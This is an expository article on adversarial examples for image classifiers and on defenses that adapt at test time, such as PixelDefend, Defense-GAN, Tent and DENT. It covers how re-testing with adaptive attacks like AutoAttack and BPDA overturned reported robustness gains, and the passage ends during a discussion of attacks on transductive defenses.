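# Defenses that adapt at test time against adversarial examples, and what re-testing found

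## Adversarial examples, static models and test-time defenses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most defenses are applied during training, after which developers fix the model's weights and the model runs the same computation on every input. A test-time defense keeps adapting after release. Before classifying each input or batch, it changes the input or the model's internal features or weights in response to the data. The fixed classifier it is added to is called the static model. Researchers disagree about whether test-time defenses make the static model harder to fool or only make it harder to test.

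Most of this research concerns image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimization to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. By making changes that were hard to see, they got AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, to label photographs it had recognized correctly as "ostrich". On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a network right about half the time, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. Images made to fool one network also fooled others fairly often, including networks trained on entirely different data.

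*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many pixel values. A linear unit multiplies each value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts each of *n* values by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have average size *m*, the sum grows by ε × *m* × *n*. This increase can be large even when ε is small, since even a 32 by 32 color image has 3,072 values. Shifts in random directions would mostly cancel out.

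### The attacker's budget and knowledge

A claim of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do. The perturbation budget (ε) is the largest change allowed. The most common rule caps the change to each pixel value separately (an ℓ∞ bound). For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so a pixel value of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it is often 4/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which set up a public leaderboard of robust models, used budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same.

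Real attackers have no reason to stay within such a budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

They also recommend assuming a white-box threat model, in which the attacker knows everything about the defense, including its architecture, weights and algorithm. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A defender may keep fresh random draws secret, but not the method for making them. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. For a test-time defense, full knowledge includes whatever the defense computes after the input arrives. An attack designed with that knowledge is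 called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues think tests without one are of very limited use.

### Adversarial training

The standard way to make a static model robust is to train it on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

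In this formula, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and the loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximum finds the change δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible, which is the attacker's problem. The average 𝔼 is over all images and labels. The outer minimum finds the weights θ that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible, which is the developer's problem. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so in practice the training program runs an attack on each batch of images and updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels.

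Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed little computation. Their attack took a single step, moving every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raised the loss. Training against it cut a digit classifier's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured this with the same attack they used in training, which Carlini and colleagues later warned is likely to make a defense look stronger than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained against a many-step attack instead and reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

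Defenses have improved since then but remain incomplete. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. At a budget of 8/255, they averaged 53.44% accuracy under attack, and the most robust one reached 75.28%. That model scored 93.6% on unaltered images, so barely visible changes removed about a fifth of its correct answers. Its robustness also came with lower ordinary accuracy, since the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% on unaltered images. Test-time defenses are meant to recover some of these losses without retraining the model, or with only a small added network.

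### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Testers therefore run an attack and count the images that survive. An image can survive because no harmful change exists, or because the attack missed one, so the measured figure can only be equal to the true value or too high. (Certification methods approach from below and prove a minimum, but as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note, that minimum is often far too pessimistic.)

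In an invented example, a classifier labels all 1,000 test images correctly when nobody attacks it. One tester runs a weak attack that fools it on 300 images and reports a robust accuracy of 70%. Another tester runs a stronger attack on the same defense, fools it on 450 images and reports 55%. Even 55% may be too high, since a third attack might fool it on 500. Results from different attacks can also be combined. If 20 of the first tester's 300 images survive the stronger attack, the two attacks together fool the classifier on 470 images, and the best available figure is 53%.

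### How the attacks work

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the basic tool. It searches for a harmful change as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the model's loss there, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The gradient's sign tells the attacker whether raising or lowering that value would make the answer more wrong.
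3. Move every value by a fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget, or the valid range for pixels, back to the edge.
5. Repeat from step 2, often dozens of times or more.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 103 and move to 105, 107 and then 109, which step 4 reduces to 108, the maximum allowed. The value may decrease later, because the gradient changes as the other pixels change.

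Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argued that PGD can fail because of its fixed step size and the usual loss function. Their variant, APGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stalled. The user chooses only the number of steps.

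The loss function can matter even more. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein added a loss that compares the model's raw class scores and is unaffected by their overall scale. One CIFAR-10 classifier in their tests had 81.30% accuracy on clean images and 79.67% under APGD with the standard loss. APGD with the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, reduced its accuracy to 41.16%.

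Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from these parts. It runs APGD with each of the two losses, then FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and then Square Attack, a random search that needs the model's output scores but not its gradients. An image counts against the model if any of the four attacks succeeds. On 49 deterministic classifiers from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop was more than 10 points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is good evidence that adversarial training works as its developers claimed.

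AutoAttack is still the standard test, but Croce and Hein built it for static models. Croce and colleagues barred from RobustBench any classifier that runs an optimization loop during inference, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely computationally intensive. That rule excludes many test-time defenses, so their developers have had to build their own evaluations, usually from three further techniques.

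In a transfer attack, the tester computes the adversarial change on another model, often the static model, and submits the result to the defended one. This takes little compute and often works, because models share weaknesses, but it is easy to get wrong. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that AutoAttack by default returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it is attacking. A tester who transfers AutoAttack's output from an already robust static model is therefore sending the defense mostly clean images.

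*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a way to attack defenses whose gradients are missing or useless. If a defense cleans an image with some procedure *g* before classifying it, the attacker runs the real *g* on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if *g* had left the image unchanged. Because *g* is supposed to return something close to its input, the resulting direction is roughly right, and enough such steps usually produce an adversarial example. The approximation can get worse when *g* runs for many iterations, as it normally does in a test-time defense.

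Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking defenses that use randomness. If a defense adds random noise, the gradient from one run partly reflects the noise in that run, so the attacker averages the gradients from several runs before each step. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of runs averaged. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to keep adversarial examples working under changes of angle and viewpoint. Attackers can combine these tools, for example by running APGD with BPDA and EOT on the complete defense.

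### Input purification and model adaptation

Croce, Gowal and colleagues divide test-time defenses by what they change. Input purification alters the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. It typically runs a small optimization over the pixels before classification. The true label is unknown at that point, so the optimization needs a goal that doesn't depend on it. For example, the defense might move the image toward one that is natural according to a generative model, or toward one for which the classifier's predictions stay consistent when the image is cropped or shifted. If the defense works, the image that reaches the classifier no longer contains the attacker's change but still shows the object.

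Model adaptation changes the classifier rather than the image. It may update some weights, add corrections to the activations (the intermediate values passed between layers), or recompute normalization statistics (the averages and spreads that many networks use to rescale activations). Defensive entropy minimization, a method from 2021, adjusts the model so that its predictions on the incoming data become more confident. When a defense adapts to a whole batch, its prediction for one image can depend on the other images in the batch, and an attacker may control some of those too.

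Both approaches are appealing because the defender seems to act after the attacker, adapting to the attacked image instead of relying on a static model fixed in advance. Similar methods had also helped with natural disturbances such as blur and noise, which gave researchers some reason for optimism. But a white-box attacker can run the same adaptation beforehand and see how the defense will respond. If the defense uses no randomness and treats each image separately, the adaptation and classifier together still assign one fixed label to each possible image. The combination can therefore have adversarial examples in the same sense as a static model, although finding one takes more computation.

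### Two explanations for a higher score

Suppose a static model scores 55% under attack and the same model with a test-time defense scores 70%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) give two possible explanations in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The defended model may admit fewer successful perturbations, or it may admit just as many but the attack fails to find them. They call the second case security via obscurity, and define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true worst-case loss and the loss the attack achieves. Nobody can compute the true worst-case loss, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the gap.

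Test-time defenses are unusually prone to obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues use this term for defenses whose design leaves an attack without useful gradients, and they describe three causes. Some operations have no gradient or a wrong one, random steps make the gradient noisy, and repeated passes through a network act like one extremely deep network, in which gradients vanish or explode. A defense that adds noise to an image and then purifies it over dozens of iterations can easily have two of these problems, and sometimes all three.

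The computation these defenses require also makes them harder to test. If a defense takes 40 times as long to run as the static model, a 100-step attack on it takes about as long as 4,000 steps on the static model, and averaging over 20 random draws raises that to 80,000. Testers with ordinary computing resources will be tempted to use fewer steps, and a shorter attack gives the defense a better score.

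Testers can catch a failing attack in several ways. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack without access to the model's internals beats one with full access, or an attack still fails on some images with no limit on how much it can change them. None of these should happen if the stronger attack is working properly. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a more direct check. The tester modifies the classifier so that every test image is guaranteed to have at least one adversarial example, then reruns the original attack. For one published defense, the original attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, since some poor attacks also pass.

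A test-time defense should be compared with its own static model under an equally strong attack. The static model already supplies some robustness, often a great deal if it was adversarially trained, and only the robustness beyond that comes from the defense. Using the same attack on both doesn't guarantee equal strength, because PGD with identical settings may come close to the best possible result on the static model but fall far short of it on the defense, where it has to work through an optimization loop. Measuring an attack's strength also requires a reference point. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that grades each attack by how close it comes to the best result from a collection of attacks, so its grades depend on the best results found so far.

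Suppose the classifier in the 1,000-image example was a static model with a test-time defense on top, and that the static model alone keeps 56% accuracy under a strong attack. A developer who tests the defended version with the weak attack gets 70% and reports a gain of 14 points. Under the strong attack, the defended version keeps only 55%, so the defense has made the model slightly less accurate and slower to run. Such results are common enough in practice. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine test-time defenses in 2022, they found no significant improvement over static defenses in any of them.

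## Where the idea came from, 2017–2020

Test-time defenses grew out of two lines of research. One used generative models to clean attacked images before classification. The other adapted deployed models to images that were blurred, noisy or otherwise unlike their training data, but it did not address deliberate attacks.

### Purification with generative models

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie in low-probability regions, where the training data has few or no images. To check this, they trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates the probability of each value in an image given the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole image. The PixelCNN assigned clearly lower probabilities to attacked images than to clean ones, although it had no information about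 the attack or the classifier. Random noise also made images less probable but caused few additional classification errors, so an improbable image doesn't necessarily fool the classifier.

The defense, also called PixelDefend, looks for a more probable image close to the input. An exact search is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimizer usually made the images less probable, so Song and colleagues used a greedy procedure. It goes through the color values one at a time, uses the PixelCNN to compute the probability of all 256 options, and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 of the original. The unmodified classifier then labels the resulting image.

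On CIFAR-10, a plain classifier scored 92% on clean images and 0% under the strongest attack tried at a budget of 8/255. With PixelDefend, it scored 85% on clean images and 46% under attack. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave the best score under attack, 70%, compared with 32% for the best model without PixelDefend.

For these results, Song and colleagues attacked the classifier alone and then purified the attacked images. They also tried to attack the whole system, using gradients computed through every purification step, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It took about ten hours to process 100 images. Song and colleagues counted this as evidence that adversarial examples for the full system are hard to find in general, and they invited others to try. But an attack that cannot move away from its starting image doesn't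 show whether there are adversarial examples nearby. Their better argument was that the two models were trained separately, so a change that makes an image more probable should have little in common with a change that makes the classifier wrong.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the input altogether. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator *G* turns a short list of numbers *z* into an image. Given an input *x*, the defense searches for the *z* whose image comes closest:

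$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

It runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points, then passes the best *G(z)* to the classifier. The classifier therefore receives only generated images, which ought to resemble clean training data. Too few or too many steps reduce accuracy. In one test on attacked handwritten digits, accuracy peaked at 93% with 400 steps and fell to 91% with 1,600, because the generator had begun to reproduce some of the attacker's changes.

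One digit classifier scored 98.8% with Defense-GAN and 21.7% without it under a one-step attack with full knowledge of the defense. Samangouei and colleagues listed the difficulty of gradient-based attacks as one of the method's advantages, since an attacker has to trace the gradient back through the whole search. Accuracy under attack rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200, and they concluded that a longer search makes the defense more robust. But a longer search also makes the gradient harder to trace, which could raise the measured accuracy by itself.

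Athalye and colleagues attacked both defenses in 2018, as part of a review of nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks completely broke six of those seven, including PixelDefend, and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN.

The BPDA attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended by PixelDefend to 9%, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had claimed. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

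Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN in two ways. They first searched the generator's outputs for images that looked like the original digit but were misclassified. They found one every time, with changes only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. If Defense-GAN searched perfectly for the generator output closest to its input, it would return such an image unchanged, so the principle behind the defense offers no protection. But its actual search is imperfect and altered these images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55%. The remaining robustness seems to have come from the search not working as intended.

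In the original tests of Defense-GAN, one attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, yet it fooled even the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time. This was a warning sign about the tests. Athalye and colleagues also did not accept slowness as protection. If an attack works equally well on two models but takes one second on the first and ten on the second, the second is no more robust. Researchers continued to work on purification anyway, later using diffusion models as the generators.

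### Adaptation to blur, noise and other natural shifts

Classifiers also fail on images that nobody has tampered with. CIFAR-10-C, a standard test of this, contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and pixelation, at five levels of severity. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) points out that training on images with one kind of corruption often doesn't make a classifier robust to another kind.

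Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, suggested learning from the test image itself. The image has no label, so they gave the model a second task that supplies its own. The program rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the model has to tell which. The two tasks share the network's early layers and have separate later ones. Developers train the model on both tasks together. After deployment, it handles each image as follows:

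1. Make randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image.
2. Take ten gradient steps on the rotation task, updating the shared layers.
3. Classify the image with the updated layers.
4. Discard the update.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps each update, so it gradually adapts to a persistent corruption. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, its error rate was often over 10 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on both tasks and then left fixed, and never more than 0.2 points higher. On clean images, its error rate was 8.2%, against 8.1% for the fixed model.

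The rotation task helps only if it is related to recognizing the object. In a test on video frames, the standard version raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but did not improve it on airplanes. Many of the airplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane in an empty sky may look plausible at any angle.

Sun and colleagues made this condition precise by proving that, for certain smooth and convex losses, a small step on the rotation task lowers the classification loss whenever the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions. Deep networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but across 75 corrupted test sets, the agreement between the gradients still had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from the standard version.

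Tent, a method introduced by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, needs no second task and no special training. It adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident, as measured by their entropy:

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_{c} p(\hat{y}_c)\,\log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

Here *p(ŷ_c)* is the probability the model assigns to class *c*. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split. Wang and colleagues chose this goal because confident predictions are more often correct and more severe corruption produces higher entropy.

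Tent changes only the network's normalization layers. It recomputes their means and variances from the current batch, then uses the gradient of the predictions' entropy to adjust a scale and a shift for each channel, which together make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Updating every weight instead never improved on the unadapted model. Tent also needs batches of images, because the entropy for a single image can be minimized trivially by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely.

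At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, Tent cut the average error from 40.8% to 14.3%, compared with 17.5% for test-time training. Most of Tent's improvement came from recomputing the averages and spreads, which alone cut the error to 17.3%. On ImageNet-C, the equivalent test for larger photographs, Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 47.4% for the best training-based method.

Tent had failures too. When Wang and colleagues applied a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Making predictions more confident helps little when most of them are wrong. Later methods tried to limit this problem. EATA, for example, updates the model only on images whose entropy is already low, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) still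 lists the accumulation of errors as a risk of entropy minimization.

### The argument for a moving target

*A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019), which presents no experiments, made a separate argument for models that keep changing. Machine learning usually assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training data and are independent of one another. Most work on adversarial examples drops the assumption of a shared distribution. Goodfellow wanted researchers to drop the assumption of independence as well, because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it.

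His example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker submits test images until one gets a wrong label, which takes about 50 attempts, and then submits that image 9,950 more times. This raises the error rate to 99.51% without perturbing any image. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it usually leaves the ordinary error rate unchanged or makes it worse. Randomness doesn't help enough, because the attacker can look for an image that the model gets wrong more than half the time.

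Whether anyone can carry out such an attack depends on the setting. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded door risks arrest with every failure, while someone trying to get a fake image past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and needs only one to pass.

Goodfellow called any fixed model a "sitting duck" and concluded that models must keep changing while in use. His simplest example is a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer if it sees one again, so an attacker can't keep exploiting the same mistake. But he showed that an attacker with a copy of the model can collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and submit each one once, for an error rate of 100%. Goodfellow hoped that better defenses would change so unpredictably that an attacker's copy would soon be out of date, but he expected them to still need other protections,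 such as declining to answer doubtful inputs and limiting the number of queries.

This argument gives test-time defenses only limited support, because a defense that uses no randomness and treats each image separately is still a fixed model in Goodfellow's sense. An attacker who finds an image that fools it can use that image again. Sun and colleagues similarly concede in an appendix that a decision boundary varying with the input is a fixed boundary within a large enough class of models.

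Computer security had tried moving targets before. Operating systems, for example, place parts of a program at random memory addresses so that attacks relying on known addresses fail. A moving-target defense repeats the randomization while the program runs. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) found that the repetition often adds much less than people expected.

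It adds nothing if the attack doesn't depend on whatever is being randomized, or if the attacker can get the program to apply its secret transformation to the malicious input. Against an attacker who guesses at random, it at most doubles the expected time to success. It helps most when the attacker has to learn a secret piece by piece, but only if the changes are frequent. Evans and colleagues calculated the odds for a four-byte key that an attacker can guess one byte at a time. If the key never changes, this takes at most 1,024 guesses. Replacing the key every 4 guesses instead of every 100 cut the attacker's chance of success by a factor of about a million. When the key was replaced only every 50 or 100 guesses, that chance soon passed 90%.

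The defense Goodfellow hoped for, which changes faster than the attacker can learn, would fall into the favorable case. PixelDefend, test-time training and Tent do not fall into it, because they follow a known procedure and have no secret key to replace.

### From corruptions to attackers

By 2020, test-time adaptation looked promising as a defense against adversarial examples. It had cut errors on corrupted images by more than half without advance knowledge of the corruption, and an adversarial perturbation looks like another kind of corruption. In a revision of their paper for a 2021 conference, Wang and colleagues noted that attackers keep adapting to defenses and suggested that "test-time adaptation could help counter such test-time attacks". Researchers soon built such defenses, including runtime masking and cleansing, and defensive entropy minimization.

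The corruption results don't justify the step, because a corruption does not respond to the defense. Snow falls the same way whether or not the model adapts to it. An attacker can choose the perturbation with the adaptation in mind. If θ(*x*) stands for the model's weights after it has adapted to an image *x*, the attacker's problem becomes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(\theta(x+\delta),\; x+\delta,\; y\big)$$

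The perturbation δ now changes the image and, through the image, the weights, so the attacker can look for a δ that makes the adaptation useless or even harmful.

An attacker can interfere with each of the regularities behind the corruption results. Sun and colleagues found that the gradients of their two tasks usually agree on corrupted images, but an attacker can search for images on which they don't. Tent relies on confident predictions being correct more often, but an attacker can aim for a confident wrong prediction, which Tent would then reinforce. Images in a corrupted batch share the same kind of damage, so the batch's averages carry information about it, but an attacker can compute a different perturbation for each image.

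A transfer attack from the static model can hide the difference, because its perturbation, like a corruption, is fixed before the defense acts. PixelDefend's original 46% came from such a test.

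## Entropy minimization at test time and its re-test, 2021–2022

In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021), Wang, Ju and colleagues turned Tent into a defense against deliberate attacks, called defensive entropy minimization (DENT). They reported that it raised the robust accuracy of strong adversarially trained models by more than 20 points. Three of DENT's five developers had worked on Tent. Another, David Wagner, had helped write the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients, so the group knew how earlier defenses had failed. Later the same year, another group found that a fairly simple attack removed almost all the gain.

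### How DENT works

Like Tent, DENT changes the model to lower the entropy of its predictions. DENT can also blur the image. It looks for the changes that solve

$$\min_{\Delta,\,\Sigma}\; H\big(f(g(x+\delta;\,\Sigma);\;\theta+\Delta)\big)$$

Here *x* + δ is the incoming image with any perturbation an attacker has added, *g* is a Gaussian blur whose width depends on Σ, and *f* is the classifier. The classifier's trained weights are θ, Δ is the change DENT makes to them, and *H* is the entropy of the resulting predictions.

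DENT handles each batch of images as follows:

1. Start from the original model.
2. Update the batch-normalization layers as Tent does, re-estimating their means and variances and taking a gradient step on their scales and shifts. If the blur is in use, adjust its width in the same step.
3. Repeat step 2. The main experiments used 30 rounds.
4. Classify the batch, then discard the changes.

Goodfellow had pointed out that developers freeze their models before release partly because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model. The reset in step 4 limits the effect of a bad update to one batch, but it also means that DENT starts every batch from weights that a white-box attacker knows.

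The blur helped most on classifiers without adversarial training. A fixed blur made one such classifier more robust but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95.6% to 86.2%. When DENT adjusted the blur's width, clean accuracy was 92.5%, because DENT reduced the blur to almost nothing on clean images. Wang and colleagues found the blur unnecessary for adversarially trained models and left it out.

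In the basic version, all 128 images in a batch share one set of scales and shifts. A stronger version, DENT+, gives each image its own set and needs only six steps. Its objective also has a term that favors spreading predictions evenly over the classes within a batch. Without such a term, a model could reach low entropy by giving every image the same label.

### What lower entropy does to a wrong answer

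Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog. Let *z* be its score for cat minus its score for dog, so that the probability of cat is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The slope of the entropy is then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -\,z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Gradient descent moves *z* against this slope, which always takes it further from zero.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a 60% probability of being a cat. One gradient step on *z*, with a step size of 4, raises this to 69%. If an attacker has lowered the probability of cat to 40%, the same step lowers it further to 31% and increases the probability the classifier assigns to dog. If the attacker has lowered it to 5%, the step lowers it to 3%. Entropy falls in all three cases, as the defense intends, but the probability of the correct answer rises only in the first.

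In a real network, DENT changes parameters deep inside the network and the images in a batch affect one another, so an update can sometimes replace a wrong label with the right one. But minimizing entropy does not in itself favor the true label. Like Tent, DENT relies on confident predictions usually being correct. Ma, Fu and colleagues confirmed in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) that this holds for ordinary images, but they also found that adversarial examples from various attacks tend to have low entropy.

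### The case for DENT

Wang and colleagues started from an imbalance between attackers and defenders, in which an iterative attack may take hundreds of steps against a model that stays fixed. DENT adapts the model to every input after the attacker has submitted it, which they called the "last move advantage". An attack also aims to move a prediction across the boundary between two classes, while entropy minimization pushes it away from the boundary. An attack usually starts from an image that the model classifies correctly, so in the early steps DENT reinforces the right answer.

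The constant updating also gives the attacker stale gradients. At step *t*, the attacker computes a new perturbation from the gradient of the model after step *t* − 1, but the model adapts again before it classifies the result.

Evans and colleagues warned in 2011 that moving-target defenses often disappoint. Wang and colleagues replied that this analysis concerned random changes that ignore the input, whereas DENT's changes depend on it. They also denied that DENT obfuscates gradients, arguing that none of the three known causes applies. They said its updates involve no randomness and don't make the model non-differentiable or numerically unstable. They also argued that vanishing or exploding gradients can't be the cause, because even a single update improves robustness.

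The reported results on CIFAR-10 were strong. The best model tested was one that Carmon and colleagues had trained in 2019 with extra unlabeled images. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 59.5% on its own, 74.7% with DENT and 82.3% with DENT+. It scored 89.6% on clean images, so DENT+ seemed to have removed most of the damage from attacks. For a weaker model, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 52.3% with DENT and 71.8% with DENT+. A classifier with no adversarial training went from 8.8% to 45.4% at a much smaller budget of 1.5/255. On ImageNet, DENT improved one adversarially trained model by more than 14 points under PGD.

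DENT+ beat the best static model on the RobustBench leaderboard by more than 15 points, but it was not listed because the leaderboard bars optimization during inference. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a new benchmark with rules for defenses that adapt.

One update step of the defense took 3.6 times as much computation as the static model, and ten steps took 25.9 times as much. At that rate, the 30 steps behind the 74.7% figure would take about 75 times as much. More steps gave higher scores, with the Carmon model reaching 68.3% after 20 steps and 76.1% after 40. Wang and colleagues concluded that the defense traded computation for robustness. Defense-GAN had also seemed to gain robustness from more computation, but its longer search may only have made the defense harder to attack.

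Adapting after the attacker has acted helps the defender much less if the attacker can predict the adaptation, and DENT's is predictable because it is deterministic and resets between batches. The claim that DENT does not obfuscate gradients is also too narrow, because it addresses only three known causes. Gradients can mislead an attack in other ways, and DENT gives the attacker outdated gradients by design.

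### DENT's own adaptive attacks

Wang and colleagues tested DENT against two attacks designed for it. One mixed adversarial and natural images in the same batch to try to keep the defense from adapting. Even in the extreme case, with one attacked image and 15 natural ones per batch, DENT did better than adversarial training alone. Their explanation was that natural images already have low entropy, so the attacked image largely determines the update.

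The other attack, which they called denying updates, runs AutoAttack on the static model and then gives the finished images to the model with DENT. On an adversarially trained model, accuracy under this attack was 42.0% without DENT and 50.0% with it. Wang and colleagues concluded that the defense still benefits from adapting after the attack is finished.

The same results should have raised concern that the direct attack, the source of the headline results, wasn't working properly. The transfer attack, which made no use of DENT, did at least as well as the direct attack, which could query DENT at every step. Accuracy was 50.4% when AutoAttack ran on the complete defense and slightly lower under the transfer attack. With a limit on the overall size of the change rather than on each pixel value, accuracy was 53.0% under the direct attack and 50.2% under the transfer attack.

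The transfer attack was weak too. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails on the static model. When it succeeds, as Croce and colleagues note, it doesn't go on to raise the model's confidence in the wrong label. Many of the resulting images lie only just on the wrong side of the boundary, where a small change in the model can bring them back. (One of DENT's developers, Evan Shelhamer, was a co-author of that 2022 study, which re-tested nine other defenses.)

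For the classifier without adversarial training, AutoAttack reduced the static model's accuracy to 11.6%, but DENT classified 82.5% of the same images correctly. Running AutoAttack on DENT itself reduced accuracy to 21.2%, so DENT had hardly made the classifier robust. The transferred images were so close to the decision boundary that any change in the model would stop them from fooling it. Wang and colleagues reported this test only for basic DENT, not for DENT+, which had the largest gains.

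### Attacking a model that adapts to the attack

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rules for testing such defenses as a game. Transduction here means learning from the same unlabeled inputs that the model has to classify. The attacker perturbs each image in a clean batch within the budget. The defender adapts the model to the perturbed batch, and a referee then measures the adapted model's accuracy on those images. The attacker knows everything about the defense except the random choices it makes after receiving the batch.

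The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{U'}\; L_a(F^*,\,U') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^* \in \arg\min_{F}\, L_d(F,\,D,\,U')$$

where *U′* is the perturbed batch, *D* is the training data and *F\** is the adapted model. The attacker's loss *L_a* measures how badly that model does on the batch, and the defender's loss *L_d* is what the adaptation minimizes, which for DENT is mainly the entropy. This is a two-level, or bilevel, optimization, since the attacker has to solve the defender's problem to find out how good any candidate batch is.

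An attacker can easily find a batch that fools a particular model, but submitting that batch causes the defense to produce a different model. An ordinary gradient attack ignores how the perturbation changes the model's weights. Accounting for that change exactly would require differentiating through the defender's whole optimization, which is often impractical.

Chen and colleagues first tried what they call the fixed-point attack:

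1. Attack the static model to get a perturbed batch.
2. Run the defense on that batch to get an adapted model.
3. Attack the adapted model to get a new perturbed batch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then submit the batch that did the most damage to the model adapted to it.

Ideally, the process settles on a batch that fools the model adapted to that batch. But it may never settle, because adapting to a batch that fools the third model may produce a fourth model that the batch doesn't fool.

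Their greedy model-space attack changes step 3 to look for one batch that fools all the models collected so far, including the static one, rather than only the latest. One version maximizes the average loss over these models, and the other maximizes the smallest loss, which focuses the attack on the model that is hardest to fool. The reasoning is that adversarial examples often transfer between models, so a batch that fools a family of similar models will probably fool the next one.

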